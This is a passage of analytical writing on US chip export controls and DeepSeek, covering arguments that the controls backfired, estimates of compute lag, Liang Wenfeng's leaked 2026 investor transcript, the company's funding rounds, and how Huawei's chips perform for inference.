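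At a trade show in Taipei in May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. He argued that the controls had given Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei customers and a reason to innovate. Huang had an interest in selling chips to China. His argument was also about who would supply Chinese laboratories in the long run, and controls can constrain DeepSeek today even if they help Huawei become a stronger supplier later.

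### The case for a delayed effect

Supporters of the controls replied that DeepSeek had bought its chips before the rules could work. According to Allen's government sources, officials expected the October 2022 rule to limit Chinese customers to the V100, a chip from 2017, and assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a replacement. They did not know that Nvidia could slow a finished A100's connections by blowing tiny fuses inside it. Nvidia sold the slowed chip as the A800 and made the H800 with a modest redesign. Former officials told Allen that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not ban the two chips until October 2023.

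On this account, V3 and R1 show what a laboratory could do with nearly the best chips of 2023. Lin and Heim argued that DeepSeek would have struggled more if an earlier ban had left it with H20s. Using their figure of 6.7, training V3 on 2,048 H20s would have taken about 380 days. Training it on 13,700 H20s, fewer than half the number SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek, would have taken only 57 days. An earlier ban would have made V3 more expensive but probably would not have prevented it.

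In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written in January 2025, Amodei argued that V3's training cost was roughly what the existing trend in AI costs predicted. He guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold per year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier, so a model of the same quality should by then have cost three to four times less. He thought V3 was also worse by a factor of about two, which brought the expected saving to eightfold. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" training Sonnet. If that meant $40 million, the trend predicted $5 million for V3, close to the published figure.

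The comparison depends heavily on Amodei's guess about the rate, though. Lin and Heim used a slower one, with the required compute halving every eight months, or falling 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, the expected cost would be roughly $7–9 million, and DeepSeek would be somewhat ahead of the trend. Nobody outside Anthropic could check the starting cost either. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and needs large numbers of chips, so he had a commercial interest in keeping them from China. Still, he called V3 a real innovation and said the controls had not been the main cause of it.

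Amodei also said DeepSeek was not "substantially more resource-constrained" than its American rivals, estimating that the rivals had two to three times as many chips. This fits poorly with how other supporters of controls used Liang's complaint, because if DeepSeek was barely short of chips in January 2025, the controls had barely begun to limit it. But Amodei's comparison counted H20s as if they were H100s. Measured by training power, the gap was closer to four- to sixfold, so Liang had more reason to complain than Amodei allowed. Amodei was mainly concerned with the future. He predicted that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips, probably in 2026 or 2027, and that smugglers could not hide purchases on that scale.

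Heim and Sihao Huang stressed the controls' effect on service, writing that AI companies use 60 to 80% of their compute to run models for customers. Running models also produces text for training new ones, so a shortage of compute for this work can slow research. DeepSeek suffered outages after R1's release and for a time stopped accepting new users. It blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a lack of chips was a far more likely cause. Months later, SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek's own service allowed 64,000 tokens of context, among the shortest of the major providers, while other companies offered more than 2.5 times as much context on the same model at the same price. Such limits suggest that DeepSeek was rationing compute, and they would not appear in R1's test scores.

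Heim has built his career on the idea that governments can steer AI through compute, and RAND does much of its work for the US government. Allen noted in his testimony, *DeepSeek: A Deep Dive*, that he had spent three years at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Neither sold chips or models, but both came from institutions that tended to treat AI as a national security issue.

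### From more chips to better models

The backfire argument's main inference has a gap, because laboratories with more chips could also use the methods DeepSeek published. R1 demonstrated what Heim and Sihao Huang called the "access effect", in which a small laboratory reaches an existing level of ability more cheaply, but not the "performance effect", in which a large laboratory uses the same savings to reach a higher level.

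Supporters of the controls made a questionable inference of their own when they moved from a lead in chips to a lead in models. Suppose one laboratory has K times the compute of another, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor g each year. If both have the same methods and make full use of their chips, the smaller one reaches the larger one's present level after t years, where

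gᵗ = K, so t = log K / log g.

In early 2025 Elon Musk's xAI had the largest known AI cluster, with 200,000 H100s, about eight times the training power that SemiAnalysis estimated for DeepSeek. An eightfold lead puts the smaller laboratory 18 months behind with Amodei's g of 4, or nearly 23 months behind with a g of 3, the rate that Allen took from Epoch AI. The smaller laboratory still advances, and the delay lasts only while the leader keeps its advantage in chips.

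In practice the lag was shorter. Amodei estimated that V3 was seven to ten months behind comparable American models. Laboratories do not devote all their chips to one model, and a follower can save effort by copying published methods or distilling a rival's answers. A company with more chips can also use them inefficiently. Meta had far more chips than DeepSeek and used eleven times as many chip-hours on Llama 3.1 405B as DeepSeek used on V3, yet V3 matched or beat Llama on most tests. A laboratory's chips limit what it can build, but its methods determine how close it gets to that limit, which is roughly what Liang meant by a gap in originality.

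### The tests of 2025

DeepSeek's attempt to replace Nvidia's chips was the first practical test of the controls after R1. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in August 2025 that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips. According to the report, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. The company returned to Nvidia's chips for training, kept Huawei's for inference, and missed a planned May release. DeepSeek did not confirm the story.

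If the report is right, Chinese chips could not yet replace those restricted by the controls for training. But the controls may not have been the only cause of the delay. Yang, a Chinese dissident who favours more precise controls, blamed American rules and scarce supply, but said Beijing's push towards Huawei had made the delay worse. DeepSeek already had Nvidia chips that could handle the training, and it lost time by trying others.

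DeepSeek itself drew the clearest link between compute and quality in its December 2025 report on V3.2, a later model built on V3's design. The company conceded that V3.2 had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less total compute, and planned to correct this with more pretraining. It also said that V3.2 often needed longer answers, which are more expensive to produce, to match the quality of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

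On reasoning tests, though, DeepSeek reported that V3.2 performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5. Its post-training used more than 10% as much compute as its pretraining, about twice the share for R1. The shortage of compute therefore showed much more in the model's breadth of knowledge than in its reasoning. DeepSeek did not attribute the shortage to export controls, and it may have been short partly because it chose to use its chips for other work. But the admission fits Liang's complaint, and it doesn't depend on outside estimates of how many chips DeepSeek has.

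Smuggling makes this evidence harder to interpret. Allen found no public sign of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, when Chinese companies could still buy H800s legally, but industry sources told him that large operations were running by early 2024. US officials suspected DeepSeek of holding banned H100s. Nvidia confirmed that the H800s used for R1 had arrived before the ban, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate this. If DeepSeek did rely on smuggled chips, its models are weaker evidence of what a laboratory can do under the rules. The controls could still limit it by making chips more expensive and harder to assemble in large numbers. An analyst told The Cipher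 Brief that they imposed a large extra cost on China even with current smuggling.

The US government changed its rules repeatedly in 2025. Lin and Heim had urged it to ban the H20, and in April the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip to China, which stopped sales. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25%. The H200 computes as fast as an H100, has more memory, and offers nearly seven times the H20's training power. The rules had barred sales of chips that powerful to China since October 2023, when the H800 began to require an export licence.

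Beijing did not welcome the chips. Its internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July over alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that the chip had any back doors. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. In December it reported that officials planned to limit purchases of the H200 as well. If Chinese officials refuse the chips, lifting an American ban gives DeepSeek no more compute. The officials were apparently willing to leave Chinese laboratories short of chips for a time so that Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers would have customers.

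## What Liang told investors in 2026, and where Chinese laboratories stand

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu held the AGI-Next conference in Beijing. The speakers came from Zhipu, Moonshot, Tencent and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. DeepSeek did not attend because its staff were busy with a new model, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). The moderator asked a panel how likely a Chinese company was to lead the world in AI within three to five years.

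Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, put the chance at 20% and called that very optimistic. He thought the United States might have ten to a hundred times as much compute as China. He said American laboratories could spend a large part of it on next-generation research, while Qwen used most of its own to serve customers.

Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, thought the chance was quite high because Chinese teams quickly reproduce whatever others have shown to work and sometimes improve on it. But he said China would have to overcome its shortage of advanced chips and find more businesses willing to pay for AI. Above all, it needed more people who would bet on unproven ideas. Yao said Chinese researchers still preferred safer problems, and he named OpenAI as the company most likely to find the next major approach.

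Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, warned that China's success with open models could mislead people, because the best American models are mostly closed. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said the gap between Chinese and American models "might still be widening". In Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026), he said only that it may not have narrowed.

Of the two explanations Liang gave in 2024, Yao had stressed a reluctance to try new things and Lin had stressed compute. When Liang spoke to investors four months after they did, he gave compute as the explanation.

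### The leaked transcript

In May 2026 Liang spoke online for about four hours to investors in DeepSeek's first outside funding round. A transcript spread on the Chinese internet in late July. Feng (2026) noted in the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek had not confirmed it was genuine, and Fan and Li (2026) wrote in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that Bloomberg had not verified it. In *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Zhang Yushuo reported the main claims from minutes that the financial news outlet Yicai had seen.

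The transcript contains many errors typical of speech-recognition software, some of which affect the meaning. One investor calls reaching the level of "Office" and "MIS" a fairly certain target, and asks how DeepSeek should divide its researchers between that and unsolved problems. The Low Down (2026), a newsletter that translated part of the session, kept "office" as an ordinary word and took "MIS" for a DeepSeek training system. The words make more sense as garbled versions of Opus and Mythos, two of Anthropic's Claude models, especially since another investor asked about "O4.7". If so, Liang was fairly certain that DeepSeek could match Opus, but saw matching Mythos only as a goal.

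Some evidence suggests that the transcript is broadly genuine. Fan and Li's sources said that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated by the leak. In the transcript, Liang also promises that later versions of the V4 model will handle images. DeepSeek's release list shows an experimental vision model in August, after the leak, and V4.1-Flash, released in September, has this ability built in.

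### Liang's figures

"The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," Liang told the investors, according to Zhang. He said all the visible differences in talent, models and applications came from differences in compute. In his view, Chinese and American laboratories drew on much the same pool of Chinese talent, but researchers in China could run fewer experiments and so learned less. He said Chinese companies were short of compute because they could not buy enough chips and because they invested less than American companies.

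Liang said DeepSeek had about 20,000 H-equivalents, a mix of chips with the combined power of 20,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. Most had arrived in the previous month or two. DeepSeek would therefore have had fewer than 10,000 at the start of the year, less than half the number implied by SemiAnalysis's early 2025 estimate. SemiAnalysis may have overcounted, although its figure also included High-Flyer's chips. Liang also had a reason to emphasise the shortage, since he was asking investors for money to buy more chips.

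Liang estimated that the largest American models have about 800 billion active parameters, compared with tens of billions for the largest Chinese ones. American companies do not publish these numbers. DeepSeek was working at around 50 billion and hoped to start training a model with 150 billion at the end of 2026 or in 2027. A model with 800 billion active parameters needs about 16 times as much arithmetic for each token as one with 50 billion, both in training and in use.

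Training a model of the largest size, Liang said, would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips, before counting any experiments. That makes four Huawei chips equal to one from Nvidia, a ratio he also gave directly. Huawei had allocated 16,000 chips to DeepSeek, which are worth

16,000 / 4 = 4,000 Nvidia chips,

or 8% of the number needed. DeepSeek's Hopper chips would help, but a GB300 does roughly two and a half times the arithmetic of an H100, so 20,000 of them equal about 8,000 GB300s. Together, the two supplies would come to about 12,000, or 24% of the requirement.

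Liang also said that DeepSeek could not afford to train such a model even if it spent all 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) from the funding round. That is $148,000 for each of 50,000 chips, considerably more than American buyers pay, but chips were scarcer and more expensive in China, and DeepSeek also needed compute for experiments and customers. Liang said his purchasing department would be doing extremely well to spend even 20 billion yuan in 2026. On this account the chip controls did constrain DeepSeek, because it had money for chips that it could not find at a reasonable price.

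ChinaTalk highlighted Liang's remark that large internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could buy some "noncompliant" chips. He did not say which rules he meant. He may have been referring to American export controls, which would fit the 2025 report that DeepSeek used smuggled chips, or to Chinese pressure on companies not to buy from Nvidia.

### Whether compute explains everything

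Two of Liang's other answers do not fit his claim that compute explains every difference. He considered continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its training has finished, the next step towards AGI. He also said that nobody had found a method that worked well, and that looking for one took few chips and mostly required ideas. He compared the search to a lucky dip that anyone could join. If he was right, a Chinese laboratory could find a method first despite a shortage of chips, and Yao's worry about researchers who prefer safe problems would matter more.

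Liang's other exception was data. Asked about post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a useful assistant, he said the gap was mainly in data labelled by skilled people. Chinese companies had started this work seriously only about six months earlier, and they needed time more than money or chips. But earlier in the session he had complained that such data was too expensive for DeepSeek. About half of its core researchers were labelling data themselves.

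| Subject | Liang in July 2024 | Liang in May 2026, according to the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | The real gap between China and the United States | Not offered as a cause of the gap |
| Talent | Chinese companies lacked confidence and did not know how to organise talented people | Almost no gap in ability, and researchers lacked experience because they lacked compute |
| Money | Had never been DeepSeek's problem | China invested less than the United States, but DeepSeek could not find enough chips to buy |
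| Chips | Bans on advanced chips were the problem | The largest bottleneck |
| Open weights | DeepSeek would keep publishing its models | Even its strongest model would probably be open |
| Outside funding | No short-term plans | A first round of about 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion of his own |

Both Liang's opinions and his audience had changed. The readers of Waves included researchers he might hire, who would be drawn to a company devoted to original work. Investors needed to know what their money would buy. By 2026 DeepSeek could also point to laboratories abroad that had adopted its methods, so Liang had less reason to complain about Chinese imitation.

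His defence of open weights had become more commercial too. DeepSeek set its prices to recover the cost of its servers in about ten months, and Liang doubted that anyone else could run its models as cheaply. Competitors could therefore download the models without taking much of its business. He conceded that this advantage would disappear if DeepSeek charged far more.

### One-twentieth of the compute

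Liang summed up DeepSeek's position as one to two years behind the United States with one-twentieth of the compute. He was vague about the lag, mentioning 6 to 12 months, 12 to 18 months and two years in the same answer. Zhang reported the lag as 12 to 18 months.

Some of that saving comes simply from being late. If g is again the factor by which better methods cut the necessary compute each year, a laboratory that arrives t years later needs gᵗ times less. The estimates from early 2025 put g at about 3 or 4:

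| Lag | Saving if g = 3 | Saving if g = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 2-fold |
| 12 months | 3-fold | 4-fold |
| 18 months | 5.2-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | 9-fold | 16-fold |

A lag of 12 to 18 months would account for a three- to eightfold saving, leaving a factor of 2.5 to 6.7 unexplained. The estimates of g are nearly two years old, and if progress has since become faster, the lag accounts for more. If progress were 7.4-fold a year, an 18-month lag would account for the whole twentyfold saving.

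Either DeepSeek's engineering or distillation could account for much of the remainder. Liang may also have been comparing whole companies, though he did not specify, and the American total would then include compute for customers and for failed experiments. In 2024 he had estimated that Chinese laboratories needed four times as much compute as foreign ones for the same result. His new figure implies that DeepSeek needs less compute than its American competitors, partly because it allows DeepSeek to reach the same result a year or more later.

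Liang wanted to cut the lag to between three and six months. Zhang presented this as a goal DeepSeek would pursue despite its limited access to chips. In the transcript, however, Liang expected to do it with much more than one-twentieth of America's compute, so his plan depended on getting more chips. He thought that overtaking the United States in every area was unrealistic while it had at least ten times the compute, but that DeepSeek might do so in a few chosen areas.

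### The money and the reaction

DeepSeek began talks on a second funding round within weeks of closing the first. Around 25 July it told prospective investors that it was suspending the deal. The talks later resumed, and on 30 October The Information reported that DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion) from nearly 30 investors. According to Zhidongxi, a Chinese technology outlet that relayed the report, DeepSeek had doubled its target midway, partly because the prices of Nvidia's best chips kept rising.

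State-owned investors provided 27% of the second round, up from 2% of the first. In May, Liang had told investors that the government would not give him "a single cent", in The Low Down's translation. By October, state-owned companies and funds had put in more than 28 billion yuan, though they expected a return. Guo Wenqing (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* ("DeepSeek's second funding round is complete! Who are the 31 investors?"), reported that the money went into a holding partnership and gave the investors no votes. Liang controls the firm that manages the partnership, according to Yicai.

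*The DeepSeek Thesis*, ChinaTalk's reading of the transcript, published in August, argued that Liang expected the United States to keep its lead in ability for now while China made AI cheap, as it had done with many manufactured goods. It added that a follower has an interest in hoping the race is far from over. It also noted that in four hours "the dangers of potential AGI never come up". The omission is striking because Liang told the investors that he expected AI eventually to develop its own successors.

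DeepSeek addressed those dangers in a risk policy published in December. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) described rules covering cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and with the best models of any kind. It can release a model that falls below the strongest open one. Before releasing a model that reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek must document that the model remains safely below the company's limits. Liang's promise of open weights now has conditions, and publishing will become harder as DeepSeek catches up.

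### The gap in December 2026

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026. Liang told investors that it was still rough and that the next version might come at the end of June, but the next release DeepSeek lists, V4-Pro, came out on 13 August. V4.1-Flash followed on 10 September. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 552 billion total parameters, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). DeepSeek said the model beat Moonshot's Kimi K3 on several tests of programming and computer use, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) reported that an October update made the model faster and its answers shorter.

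Test scores like these measure performance on tasks that the developer has usually chosen, and they can miss how well a model works in practice. Yao said in January, in ChinaTalk's translation, that Anthropic's Claude might not top the programming rankings, but that everyone knew it was one of the most usable models. Beating Opus 5 on some tests therefore does not show that DeepSeek has closed the lag Liang described.

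The hardware gap is easier to measure, at least for inference. At the start of December DeepSeek published the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's 950 chips, along with results from its live service. Liu Xiaojie (2026), in *DeepSeek开源引爆行情，华为昇腾概念股14股涨停* ("DeepSeek's open-source release sets off a rally, and 14 Huawei Ascend stocks hit their daily limit"), compared them with DeepSeek's results for an unnamed rival chip:

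| Measure | Huawei 950 | Rival chip |
|---|---|---|
| Typical wait for the first token | 277 milliseconds | 205 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second for one user | 138 | 239 |
| Revenue per chip per hour, at DeepSeek's off-peak prices | 118 yuan | 318 yuan |

Because the prices are the same for both chips, the revenue figures reflect how much work each chip does, and the rival chip does 2.7 times as much as Huawei's. People in the industry think the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200. Liang's ratio of four to one was for the newer GB300, so the two figures are compatible. DeepSeek's results cover only inference, so they do not show whether Huawei's chips can train a leading model. DeepSeek reportedly failed to train one with them in 2025.

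Even so, running models on Huawei's chips could help with training. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the Chinese research institute CCID, told Science and Technology Daily that moving inference to Chinese chips could free some high-end chips for developing new models. That would ease the problem Lin described in January, when he said that customers used up most of Qwen's compute. DeepSeek was still short of compute in November, when Yicai reported that the company had begun to limit free users.

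A laboratory's chip count is the most direct measure of how much research it can do, but also the hardest to check. Smuggled chips do not appear in Nvidia's reported sales to China, so nobody can check Liang's figure of 20,000 against those sales.
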